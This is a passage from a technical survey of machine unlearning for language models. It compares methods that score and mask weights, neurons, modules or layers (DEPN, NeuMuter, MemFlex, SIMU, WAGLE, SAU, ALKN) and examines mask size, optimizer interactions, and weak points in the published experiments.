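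A true Fisher estimate is slower because it squares each example's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training code sums the gradients over a batch. Selective synaptic dampening also needs importance values for the full training data. Users can compute these once and store them, but for a large language model they would have to use a sample of the data. Liu and colleagues' shadow model adds another fine-tuning run.

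Memory can be a tighter limit than time. At 16 bits per number, storing one gradient value for every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Scores that use both the forget and retain sets need twice that, unless they are computed for one part of the model at a time. The finished mask takes less than 1 gigabyte at one bit per weight.

Tuning takes longer than scoring the weights. Jia and colleagues chose $\gamma$ and searched for the best mask size separately for each task, and Anjarlekar and Pombra tried four sizes. Evaluating each setting requires a full unlearning run. At 30 minutes a run, trying four mask sizes takes two hours, nearly 30 times as long as computing WAGLE's score.

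## Scoring neurons, modules and layers

Scoring every weight takes gigabytes of memory, and a single weight's score can change a lot between samples of forget examples. Several methods therefore score larger units, such as neurons, modules or layers, and treat all the weights in a unit alike.

In LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the value vector of each MLP neuron has 4,096 weights. Averaging their scores would cut the error by a factor of 64 if the errors were independent, but they aren't fully, so the real gain is smaller. A mask over the model's 352,256 MLP neurons takes 44 kilobytes, compared with over 800 megabytes for a mask over all its weights. Neurons are also easier to study than single weights, which rarely mean anything by themselves. A researcher can look at the texts that activate a neuron, as Geva and colleagues did, or switch it off and see what the model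 can no longer do.

The drawback is that a unit contains both weights that unlearning needs to change and weights it should leave alone. Neurons often serve several facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) identified about four neurons per fact in BERT-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Switching off the neurons for one capital would therefore probably damage the model's knowledge of others.

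A unit's score also depends on how its weights' scores are combined. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, multiplied each weight by its gradient in three models. The weights with the most extreme scores, two in every million, were mostly in the last layer, but the average magnitude was highest in early and middle layers. The average signed score was close to zero in every layer because positive and negative scores cancelled. Someone using these scores to choose layers could pick the last layer or earlier ones, depending on how they combined the scores.

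### Silencing and training need different scores

A method can silence the units it chooses, fully or partly, or it can train them and freeze everything else. A score that is good for choosing which units to silence can be poor for choosing which to train, as is also true of SNIP's score for single weights.

Recall that an MLP layer's output is the sum of its value vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by its neuron's activation $a_i$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss on a forget answer with respect to that output. Switching off neuron $i$ removes $a_i v_i$ from the output, and one step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta a_i g$ to its value vector. To first order, these raise the loss by

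$$\text{silencing: } -a_i\,(v_i\cdot g) \qquad\qquad \text{training: } \eta\,a_i^2\,\|g\|^2$$

Two invented neurons show how far these can diverge when $g = (1, 0)$:

| Neuron | Activation | Value vector | Rise in loss from silencing | Rise in loss from one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 9η |
| Q | 1 | (−4, 0) | 4 | η |

Q supports the forget answer, so switching it off makes that answer less likely. P currently contributes nothing to the answer, but it is so active that a small change to its value vector has a large effect. A method that silences neurons should therefore choose Q, while one that trains them would lower the answer's probability fastest through P. For a single token, ranking a layer's value vectors by gradient size gives the same order as ranking its neurons by activation, because they all share the same $g$. Neither formula uses the retain set,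 and a neuron that is very active on forget text may be just as active on other text.

### Switching neurons off

Dai and colleagues score a neuron by following the probability of the right answer, $P$, as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value $\bar a_i$. The technique, called integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\text{Att}_i = \bar a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar a_i}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{j}{m}\bar a_i\big)}{\partial a_i}$$

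They use $m = 20$ steps. Integrating over the whole path matters because a neuron's effect can level off. Suppose raising an activation from 0 to 1 lifts the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and raising it further to its normal value of 2 changes nothing. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a score based only on that gradient would miss the neuron. The integral gives 0.8, which is the neuron's full effect.

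If only one neuron varies, the integral equals the drop in probability from switching that neuron off, which two runs of the model would measure directly. Gradients save time because scaling a whole layer's activations together gives a gradient for every neuron in one pass. The score then only approximates the effect of switching off one neuron. Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact using nine prompts, which is too little time to run 20 separate passes per prompt for each of BERT-base's 36,864 MLP neurons.

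"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept only the neurons shared by most prompts for a fact, to filter out those that respond to a prompt's wording. Switching off these neurons, about four per fact, cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. Switching off a similar number chosen by activation cut it by 1.5%, as expected from the silencing formula.

*DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted this score to find "privacy neurons", which help a model reproduce private information. A phone number spans several tokens, so DEPN replaces $P$ in the sum with the log-probability of each token and adds the results over the tokens. (The paper's printed integral runs from 0 to $\bar a_i$ and also has $\bar a_i$ in front, which counts the activation twice, but its discrete sum is correct.) When there are several texts to forget, DEPN finds the highest-scoring neurons for each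 text and selects those that appear for the most texts. It then sets their activations to zero, without any training.

They fine-tuned BERT-base on emails from the company Enron and tried to remove 20 phone numbers by switching off 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the total. They measured exposure, which reflects how highly the model ranks the true number among all possible numbers. A drop of 1 means that the number's position in the ranking has doubled. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts other Enron emails, and lower is better. This study included a random group of equal size:

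| Neurons switched off | Exposure | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.54 | 3.07 |
| 200 at random | 12.48 | 3.07 |
| 200 by Dai and colleagues' score | 10.75 | 3.10 |
| 200 by DEPN's score | 9.78 | 3.11 |

Choosing DEPN's neurons reduced exposure more than choosing random ones, but the random neurons achieved just over half of DEPN's reduction with no measurable harm to perplexity. A BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so DEPN still left much of the memorization in place.

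A more serious weakness is that DEPN's effect depends on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested phone numbers that followed the words "Contact me at" in the training emails. Exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt, but only from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at". This suggests that DEPN mainly blocked one way of retrieving the numbers, though Wu and colleagues present the results as evidence of robustness because exposure fell for every prompt.

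The method also works poorly on large batches. When Wu and colleagues switched off 2,000 neurons for 1,000 texts containing phone numbers, exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose from 3.07 to 3.81.

### Learning how far to turn neurons down

DEPN scores neurons one at a time, but the effect of silencing a group can differ from the sum of the individual effects. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, avoid this by learning the whole mask at once. Their method, NeuMuter, gives each MLP neuron a multiplier $m_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the layer's output becomes $\sum_i m_i a_i v_i$. It freezes the model's weights and trains only the multipliers, to minimise

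$$-L_f + \lambda L_n + \eta R$$

$L_f$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set, which training increases. $L_n$ measures how much the model's predictions change on "neighbour" texts, which BERT produces by replacing the words of each forget text one at a time. These texts keep much of the grammar but lose the specific content, so they help protect neurons that serve language in general. With them, NeuMuter needs no retain data. $R$ is the expected share of neurons that the mask switches off completely, and here $\eta$ is the weight on that penalty.

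After training, NeuMuter resets most multipliers to 1 and keeps the learned values for the selected neurons. It then multiplies each value vector by its multiplier to build the change into the weights. If the multiplier is above zero, the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction.

Hou and colleagues tested NeuMuter on GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. They unlearned 32 memorised passages of 200 tokens each, stopping when the model could reproduce them no better than text it had never seen. The largest model's average accuracy on nine language tasks fell by 0.1%. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, perplexity on ordinary text was 17.9 after NeuMuter and 246.4 after a method that switched off neurons chosen by integrated gradients. On TOFU, NeuMuter had better forget quality than the benchmark's standard methods with both Phi-1.5 and LLaMA-2-7B.

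The NeuMuter experiments did not include random neurons as a baseline. NeuMuter also turns neurons down gradually and preserves the model's predictions on neighbour texts, so its advantage over integrated gradients may have little to do with which neurons it selects.

They also report that memorised data involves about 1% of MLP neurons. Their selection rule sorts the multipliers from smallest to largest and adds them up until they reach 5% of the total. Because the smallest come first, the sum must include at least 5% of the neurons. The rule can select only 1% if nearly all the other multipliers are exactly 1. The cut-off is then also 1, and the rule selects every neuron that training turned down. The number of these neurons depends on the settings $\lambda$ and $\eta$, so the 1% figure is better read as the share of neurons that was enough to suppress the text under these settings.

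Many of the selected neurons may have been unnecessary. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, NeuMuter selected more neurons in the early layers than in the later ones. But masking the first ten layers lowered the share of tokens the model recalled correctly by only 2.26%, while masking later layers lowered it by 55.03%. Masking eight layers worked about as well as masking all of them.

### Comparing gradient directions

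Grouping weights, for example into modules, allows a finer comparison of the forget and retain gradients. The cosine of the angle between a module's two gradients measures how much their directions differ, whereas the gradients for a single weight can only have the same sign or opposite signs.

Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, use this comparison in a method called MemFlex. They replace the correct answers in the forget set with random ones, compute the gradient, repeat this five times and average the results to get $G_f$. The same procedure on the retain set gives $G_r$. MemFlex selects module $i$ if

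$$\cos(G_{f,i}, G_{r,i}) < \mu \quad\text{and}\quad \|G_{f,i}\| > \sigma$$

where $\|G_{f,i}\|$ is the average absolute gradient. The first condition looks for modules where unlearning is less likely to disturb retained knowledge, and the second for modules where the forget loss is sensitive. Because MemFlex trains the selected modules, a score that uses gradient size suits its purpose.

The direction test is lenient, however, because Tian and colleagues set $\mu$ between 0.92 and 0.96, which lets a module pass with gradients only 16 to 23 degrees apart. Such high thresholds may be necessary because both gradients come from training on random answers, which could make them similar throughout the model.

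The MemFlex paper tests the method on its own benchmark, KnowUnDo, which measures whether a model can forget some facts about a subject and keep others. For a fictitious author, the model should forget the email and home addresses but keep the genre and awards. For a copyrighted book, it should stop rewriting the story but still be able to review it. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat first learned this material through LoRA fine-tuning, so the modules MemFlex selects are LoRA modules. In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage of predictions on forget examples that were wrong, and "kept" is the percentage on retain examples that were right. The baseline shown is the one with the best average of the two scores.

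| Model and task | MemFlex: forgotten / kept | Best baseline: forgotten / kept |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, privacy | 83.0 / 81.8 | 90.4 / 66.0 |
| LLaMA, copyright | 100.0 / 80.2 | 99.4 / 64.1 |
| Qwen, privacy | 89.4 / 78.2 | 95.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen, copyright | 99.3 / 80.3 | 99.9 / 55.6 |

MemFlex kept much more in all four cases, although it forgot less on the privacy tasks. But Tian and colleagues trained MemFlex at a learning rate of 0.0003, six times that of the baselines. Its training includes ordinary gradient descent on the retain set, so the larger steps may have helped it recover retained answers. Updating all the weights at the same learning rate would show how much the selection contributed. They also didn't try a random set of modules, and when Lee and colleagues adapted the score to value vectors, random vectors gave better results than those chosen by the score.

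### Training what an attribution score picks

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) uses DEPN's score, which measures the effect of silencing a neuron, to choose which neurons to train. It scales each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in three or five steps and adds up the gradients of the loss. A neuron enters the mask if its score exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest score in its layer. SIMU then unlearns with gradient difference and Sophia, an optimizer that estimates the loss's curvature. It applies the mask to the optimizer's running averages and again to the finished step, including weight decay, so unselected neurons stay fixed.

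The printed formula has a sign problem. A neuron that makes the forget answer more likely lowers the loss, so its score is negative. Choosing the highest scores would therefore select neurons that make the answer less likely. The code may take absolute values, but the paper doesn't mention this.

SIMU's "neurons" also differ from those in DEPN and NeuMuter. Agarwal and colleagues count 131,072 in LLaMA-2-7B, or 4,096 in each of its 32 layers. That matches the number of outputs from the MLP's last matrix, but each layer has 11,008 MLP neurons in the usual sense. Selecting one of SIMU's units therefore lets one entry of every value vector in the layer change, so the unit is harder to interpret as a store for particular facts.

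For TOFU, SIMU selected 722 of these units in LLaMA-2-7B, or 0.6%. They contain about 8 million weights. But SIMU also trains the roughly 2.1 billion weights in the attention matrices without a mask. It can therefore change about 32% of the model's weights, and the selected units account for less than half a percent of those.

On TOFU, SIMU retained more knowledge than a full update with the same optimizer, but it also forgot less. Its exact-match rate was 78.0% on the retain set, compared with 72.3% for the full update, and 20.0% on the forget set, compared with 10.3%. The paper's combined score was about 0.796 for both methods. SIMU did better on LUME, a benchmark of creative texts, fake personal details and real documents. It scored 0.71 for retained knowledge, compared with 0.62 for the full update, and both methods reduced the forget-set knowledge score to zero.

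Agarwal and colleagues did not test randomly selected units or try training attention alone. Nearly all the trainable weights are in attention, so SIMU's gains could come from freezing most of the MLP weights, regardless of which few units stay trainable.

SIMU selected a much larger share of the units in OLMo-1B, a smaller model, with 90% for TOFU and 70% for LUME. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2-7B concentrates the forget information in fewer units. The threshold could also explain the difference. It depends on the highest score in each layer, so a single unit with an unusually large activation can raise it so far that few others pass.

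They also compared a mask that excluded units also important to the retain set with one that included them. Including these shared units gave better results on LUME with OLMo-1B, though they describe the difference as small. If the difference holds up, excluding every shared unit from the mask may take away weights that training needs to forget one thing while preserving another.

### Ranking whole layers

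Freezing whole layers can save time, unlike freezing scattered weights. Datta and colleagues used weight-adjusted gradients, $-\theta_i\, g_i$, to choose which layers to train. This is the product SNIP uses, but with the sign reversed and no absolute value. To score a layer, they ranked every weight in the model and averaged the ranks of the weights in that layer. They tried three rankings, which favoured the lowest scores, the highest scores and the largest magnitudes. In each case they trained the top 75% of layers with gradient difference and froze the rest.

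They computed the scores on TOFU's forget set and unlearned 10% of its authors from LLaMA-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B, with three runs per setting. The truth ratio in this table is close to 1 when the model assigns about equal probability to right and wrong answers to forget questions, so higher is better in every column. The ranges are standard errors.

| Layers trained | LLaMA: utility | LLaMA: truth ratio | Gemma: utility | Gemma: truth ratio |
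|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.565 ± 0.014 | 0.497 ± 0.056 | 0.532 ± 0.039 | 0.289 ± 0.031 |
| 75%, lowest scores | 0.578 ± 0.008 | 0.546 ± 0.043 | 0.549 ± 0.010 | 0.311 ± 0.014 |
| 75%, highest scores | 0.575 ± 0.006 | 0.541 ± 0.023 | 0.567 ± 0.040 | 0.340 ± 0.004 |
| 75%, largest magnitude | 0.562 ± 0.002 | 0.589 ± 0.006 | 0.589 ± 0.042 | 0.360 ± 0.008 |

The masked runs generally did better, although many of the differences are small compared with the errors. Unlearning was also 1.2 times as fast on LLaMA and 2.6 times as fast on Gemma.

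Datta and colleagues did not test random layers, but two of their rankings can be compared. The highest-score ranking of weights reverses the lowest-score ranking, so averaging the ranks puts the layers in exactly opposite orders. Each mask freezes seven of LLaMA-3.2-3B's 28 layers, and the seven that one mask freezes are the seven that the other ranks first. Yet the two masks gave almost the same results on this model. This suggests that training fewer layers may matter more than which layers are trained, although the largest-magnitude ranking had the best truth ratio on both models.

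The researchers also used the same score to choose individual weights to remove. They computed it on coding, mathematics and common-sense tasks, then set the weights with the most extreme scores to zero. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, removing about 1,500 of the 3 billion weights brought performance close to zero on most tests. Removing as many weights chosen by size or gradient alone did not collapse performance as consistently. Weights can therefore be safe to include in a trained layer even if deleting them ruins the model's performance.

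### The five methods compared

| Method | Unit | Score | Operation | Uses retain data? | Random group of equal size tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN | MLP neuron | Integrated gradients | Switch off | No | Yes |
| NeuMuter | MLP neuron | Learned multiplier | Turn down | No, uses neighbour texts | No |
| MemFlex | LoRA module | Direction and size of gradients | Train | Yes | No |
| SIMU | Output of the MLP's last matrix | Integrated gradients | Train, along with all attention matrices | Yes | No |
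| Weight-adjusted gradients | Layer | Average rank of weight times gradient | Train | In training only | No |

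## Setting the size of the mask and deciding whether to revise it

A score ranks weights or units. The practitioner must still choose how many of the top-ranked ones to include in the mask, and whether to keep the same mask for the whole run.

Published sizes range from less than 0.1% of a model's weights to 95%. SalUn lets half of the weights change, while Jia and colleagues found that WAGLE forgets best on TOFU when 80% to 95% can change. That range is easy to misread because their paper uses "sparsity" in two senses. However, their appendix plots forgetting against the "weight selection ratio", so 80% to 95% is the share that may change, and the mask freezes the other 5% to 20%. Most methods that select neurons choose 10% of them or fewer, and DEPN switched off about 0.5%. Qian and colleagues let about 6 million weights change in their TOFU tests, less than 0.1% of the larger model they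 used. In some other tests they allowed 457 million, about 6% of the model.

### Size and forgetting

Before developing WAGLE, Jia and colleagues ran a pilot with Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies a weight's size by the size of the inputs it receives. They ran NPO on TOFU and updated only the weights that Wanda would keep. As they updated fewer weights, forgetting fell sharply and utility improved. In their main experiment, NPO with a Wanda mask scored 0.33 for unlearning efficacy, compared with 0.96 for a full update and 0.24 for the original model. Its utility was much higher than the full update's (0.86 against 0.56), but that is expected of a model that has barely forgotten anything.

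The pilot does not separate the effect of how many weights are updated from the effect of which ones are chosen. Wanda ranks weights by how much they contribute to the model's normal operation, without using the forget set. A random mask still reached 0.95 with NPO, so freezing some weights does not in itself prevent forgetting.

A smaller mask also makes the optimizer's first steps shorter. Adam-family optimizers start by moving every trainable weight about equally far, so the length of the update grows with the square root of the number of trainable weights. At the same learning rate, the first step with a 1% mask is about a tenth as long as with a full update. With a small mask, the model therefore tends to forget less and preserve more, whichever weights the mask contains. A fair comparison of mask sizes requires tuning the learning rate separately for each size.

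The range of 80% to 95% comes from measuring only forgetting. This favours large masks, because the main reason to freeze weights is to protect retained knowledge, which those measurements leave out. The best share also differed between forget losses, and Jia and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no efficient, automatic way to choose it.

### How much two masks overlap by chance

Researchers often compare masks by their Jaccard overlap, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose two random masks each have update share $r$. A weight is in both with probability $r^2$ and in at least one with probability $2r - r^2$, so the expected overlap in a large model is

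$$\frac{r^2}{2r-r^2} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

Large masks also have to overlap. Two masks that each cover 80% of the weights must share at least 60% of them.

| Update share | Overlap expected by chance | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.900 |

An overlap of 0.9 between two 95% masks is not evidence of whether the scores agree. Comparing the weights they freeze is more useful, because each mask freezes 5% of the model, and two random sets of that size have an expected overlap of only 0.026.

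The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from a large mask about where a model stores knowledge. Jia and colleagues examined an 80% WAGLE mask on TOFU. It selected a larger share of the weights in the MLP and in attention's value and output matrices than in the query and key matrices, and a larger share in early and middle layers than in late ones. But even if the mask selected every weight in a module, that module's share would be only 1.25 times the average. With a 10% mask, it could be ten times the average. The clearer finding is that the frozen weights came disproportionately from the query and key matrices.

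Overlap is more informative for small masks. Qian and colleagues chose masks of equal size for NPO and for SimNPO, a variant that drops NPO's comparison with the original model, and found an overlap of about 0.143, which means that the masks shared a quarter of their members. Two random masks of that size would share only about 0.3% of their members in the larger model and 1% in the smaller one. The two losses therefore select some of the same units, but three quarters of each mask depends on the choice of loss.

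### Applying the mask to the optimizer's step

A mask should filter the optimizer's finished step, because weight decay can otherwise move frozen weights. How far they move depends on the optimizer. Without a mask, AdamW changes a weight by

$$-\eta\left(\frac{\hat a}{\sqrt{\hat b}+\varepsilon} + \omega\theta\right)$$

where $\hat a$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat b$ is a running average of its square, and $\omega$ sets the weight decay. If code zeroes only the gradient, the first term vanishes for a weight that was never in the mask, but $\omega\theta$ remains. The drift is small. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, a frozen weight shrinks by about 0.01% in 1,000 steps. Still, the weight is no longer frozen, and the drift affects every weight outside the mask.

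The older Adam optimizer can cause a much larger error because common implementations add the decay term to the gradient before rescaling it. For a frozen weight, the decay term is then the whole gradient, and rescaling turns it into a step of about full size. Frozen weights would move towards zero about as fast as the selected weights change.

If the mask changes during training, a weight that leaves it can also keep moving, because the optimizer still holds a running average of its past gradients. With the usual setting, where the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, the weight can drift by the equivalent of about nine more steps. Applying the mask to the finished update prevents this as well.

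Low numerical precision can stop selected weights from changing. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 is lost to rounding unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights. The share of weights selected for updating is therefore only an upper limit on the share that changes.

Many programs store each entry of a mask in a whole byte instead of one bit, so a mask for 7 billion weights takes 7 gigabytes instead of about 0.9. The optimizer's running averages take about 56 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. With a 1% mask, a program that stored averages only for the selected weights would need less than 1 gigabyte, including a record of the weights' positions. But ordinary training code stores averages for every weight in a partly frozen matrix.

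### Models that have already been pruned

Pruning limits which weights a mask can use. A pruned weight has to stay at zero, or the model loses the sparse pattern that makes it more efficient to run. But the forget loss may depend on that weight. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, would remove weight B from the earlier example even though B had the largest forget gradient.

*Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAU, a method for pruned models. It scores each weight by its average squared gradient on the forget set, then selects the top 30% of the surviving weights in each layer. In a model with half its weights pruned, this is 15% of the original number. Selecting 10%, 30% and 50% of the surviving weights gave average combined scores of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.52 on TOFU, so the choice made little difference within that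 range.

SAU also tries to make up for the missing weights by multiplying the gradient of surviving weight $i$ by

$$W_i = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{S_i}{\sum_{j\,\text{surviving}} S_j}\,\sum_{j\,\text{pruned}} S_j$$

where $S_i$ is the weight's score and $\alpha$ is 0.1. As printed, this should do almost nothing. In a half-pruned matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an average surviving weight has about one eight-millionth of the surviving total. If the pruned scores sum to 1, its gradient grows by about one part in 80 million. Moreover, Wang and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each gradient by its own typical size and so largely cancels any constant multiplier. Yet they report that this step improved the combined score by 8.5% on average and raised utility with gradient difference from 0.47 to 0.62. Either the code differs from the formula or the gain has another cause.

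Wang and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and tested four unlearning methods on three sizes of TOFU forget set. In the main results, SAU raised the combined score in all 12 comparisons with magnitude pruning, but in only 7 of 12 with Wanda. For NPO on the 10% task, the score was 0.57 without pruning, 0.45 after magnitude pruning and 0.52 when SAU was added.

Wang and colleagues' NPO figures on TOFU suggest that the damage from pruning was lost utility, which fell from 0.47 to 0.31. They attribute the damage to poorer forgetting, reading a rise in the "memorization" score from 0.74 to 0.79 as a sign that the model still retained the forget set. But a higher score means more forgetting, since the original model scores 0.06 and a model retrained without the forget set scores 0.72. Pruning did weaken forgetting on WMDP, where it raised biology accuracy after NPO from 27% to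 35%. SAU brought it down to 31%.

The order of pruning and unlearning also matters. In the opening example of their paper, Wang and colleagues prune a model after unlearning, and it again names an author it had seemed to forget. A shortage of trainable weights can't explain this, because no training follows the pruning. They also say that the pruned baselines were unlearned first and then pruned, whereas SAU starts from a pruned model. If that description is accurate, part of SAU's advantage may come from unlearning after pruning.

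### Learning the mask during training

SalUn, WAGLE and SAU compute their masks once. Other methods let the mask change with the model, and some recompute it at every step to make forgetting harder to reverse. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes changing the mask to limit the damage that accumulates when unlearning requests arrive one after another. Its method, ALKN, encourages updates to different weights in each round.

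ALKN builds on task vectors, so it fine-tunes the model on the forget set and then subtracts 0.8 times the resulting change. During fine-tuning it keeps a running score $s$ for each weight, starting at zero, and updates it at every step by

$$s \leftarrow s + \kappa\, g_u \odot g_r - \mu M$$

Here $g_u$ is the gradient of the training loss on the forget set, $g_r$ is the gradient on the retain set, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the subtraction. $M$ marks the weights that earlier rounds selected, so the last term makes the method less likely to select them again. All weights can change at first, but the threshold rises until only the 30% with the highest scores can still change. Weights with low scores therefore move a little before they freeze.

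The plus sign in this rule appears to be a mistake. If both gradients at a weight are positive, fine-tuning on the forget set lowers the weight, so subtracting that change raises the weight and increases the retain loss. The weight's score should therefore go down, but the printed rule raises the score. Differentiating the objective in the paper gives a minus sign, which disappears in the last step of the appendix derivation. The code may still be correct.

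The product $g_u \odot g_r$ also dominates WAGLE's score when $\gamma$ is tiny. ALKN keeps the product's sign and adds it up over many batches, so one unusual batch has less influence. On TOFU, though, this comes to only about 15 steps per round, since each round covers four authors (80 question-answer pairs) in five passes at a batch size of 32.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues ran five rounds on Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The table gives results after the fifth round. Rouge measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output, and they treat a score of about 0.35 on the forget set as sufficient forgetting.

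| Method | Forget-set Rouge | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.985 | 0.524 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.323 | 0.184 |
| Plain task vectors | 0.303 | 0.296 |
| WAGLE | 0.373 | 0.301 |
| ALKN without the learned mask | 0.307 | 0.389 |
| ALKN | 0.331 | 0.453 |

The learned mask raised utility by 0.064, although the model also forgot slightly less with it. After the first round the gain in utility was only 0.008, so the mask seems to help mainly by limiting the damage that builds up over several rounds. But it can't keep the rounds fully separate, because at most three masks that each cover 30% of the weights fit into a model without overlapping.

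The experiment does not show that a changing mask works better than a fixed one, because ALKN and WAGLE use different unlearning methods. The study includes neither a fixed 30% mask within ALKN nor a random mask that shrinks on the same schedule. ALKN also stores two extra numbers per weight, the running score and the retain gradient. To save memory, Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest storing only the signs of the larger retain gradients.

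They also mask the gradient, and they report using Adam with a weight decay of 0.01. If their code adds the decay to the gradient, as is usual for Adam, the weights outside the mask kept moving at nearly full speed.

### Do locations go stale?

The argument for revising a mask is that the important parts of a model move during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this movement in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during ordinary fine-tuning. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of weight matrices and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on the task. They measured each connection's importance by intervening on it and recording how much the output changed. They defined the distance between two circuits as the sum of the changes in importance over all connections.

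Circuits moved substantially when every weight could change, even for tasks the model had already mastered. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before training is a poor guide to which parts will matter later. A mask based on it may freeze components that the model would otherwise have learned to use for the task.

Their results are less worrying for unlearning methods that select MLP neurons. Attention circuits changed much more than MLP circuits on every task, and Chen and colleagues link attention with skills and MLP layers with factual knowledge. They suggest that locating components before training has seemed to work because researchers mostly applied it to knowledge tasks, including unlearning. Part of the gap between attention and MLP circuits could come from the measure, which adds up changes across connections and so has more to count where there are more connections.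 The models in these experiments were also trained to learn tasks, not to forget facts. In unlearning, a stale mask would matter most if training suppressed the route to a fact in the selected weights but the model could still retrieve it through the frozen weights.

### Scoring a group by the effect of its update

Qian and colleagues treat the first mask and any later revision as separate decisions. In a controlled experiment, they found that knowing where a model stores a fact was a poor guide to which weights to update. They therefore score each group of weights by the predicted effect of updating it. In their TOFU and LACUNA tests, a group is the value vector of one MLP neuron.

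Let $u_0$ be the direction that the unlearning loss gives at the start, so that a small step takes the model from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0-\eta u_0$. If only group $g$ may change, the step is $\eta P_g u_0$, where $P_g$ sets every other coordinate to zero. For any loss $\ell_q$ with gradient $g_q$, a first-order expansion gives

$$\ell_q(\theta_0-\eta P_g u_0) \approx \ell_q(\theta_0) - \eta\,\langle P_g g_q,\, P_g u_0\rangle$$

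The predicted effect of updating the group is therefore

$$e_{g,q} = -\langle P_g g_q,\, P_g u_0\rangle$$

With gradient ascent, $u_0$ is minus the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set. If $\ell_q$ is that same loss, the effect is the squared length of the group's gradient, as in the earlier formula for training a value vector. Other losses give different directions and therefore different rankings.

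Qian and colleagues compute this effect on four sets of examples. Write $f$ for the effect on the forget set, $d_r$ for the retain set, $d_p$ for other behaviour that unlearning should protect, and $n$ for neutral text. The Intervention Score combines the four as

$$\text{score} = \frac{f - \max(0,\, d_r,\, d_p)}{\epsilon + |n|}$$

A positive $f$ predicts forgetting, and a positive $d_r$ or $d_p$ predicts damage. The score subtracts only the larger of the two kinds of damage, and a group gets no credit for improving retained knowledge. Three invented groups show how it behaves when $\epsilon$ is negligible:

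| Group | Forgetting | Retain damage | Protected damage | Neutral effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1 |

Z ranks last because updating it would cause more damage than forgetting. Y ranks first even though updating it would achieve only a sixteenth as much forgetting as updating X. As with the gradient ratio, dividing by a small number can give a high rank to a group that hardly matters.

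The score also predicts a plain gradient step, because Qian and colleagues compute $u_0$ before the optimizer rescales it. This makes the ranking reflect the loss and not the optimizer's internal estimates. An Adam-family optimizer would move every weight in the group by a similar amount, which could change the ranking.

### Revising the mask at a checkpoint

The simplest version of the method keeps the highest-scoring groups for all 200 steps. The revised version pauses at step 160 and saves the model together with the optimizer's state, the order of the data and the random-number state. From there it works as follows:

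1. It builds four alternative masks by replacing the lowest-scoring 1%, 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the selected groups with the best groups that missed the cut.
2. It runs a probe of 20 steps with the original mask and another 20 with the 1% replacement, both from the saved state.
3. If the replacement is not ahead by more than a preset threshold, training continues with the original mask.
4. Otherwise it runs all five masks to step 200 and keeps the model with the best result.

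The result is $J$, the gain in forgetting minus the damage to other behaviour. Qian and colleagues estimate that a run with gradient difference takes 1.1 times the usual computation if the probe does not trigger the full comparison and 1.8 times if it does.

The revision uses the ranking from step 0 to choose which groups leave and enter the mask, without rescoring them at step 160. If the important locations had moved to groups that ranked low at the start, this procedure would not find them.

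### Results on TOFU

Qian and colleagues compared their revised masks with ten other ways of choosing value vectors on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how much worse six of the ten did on $J$.

| Selection method | Trailed by, with NPO | Trailed by, with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL, a gradient-based method | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| FILA's importance ratio | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.007 |
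| Most active neurons | 0.041 | 0.155 |
| MemFlex | 0.095 | 0.210 |
| WAGLE | 0.136 | 0.298 |

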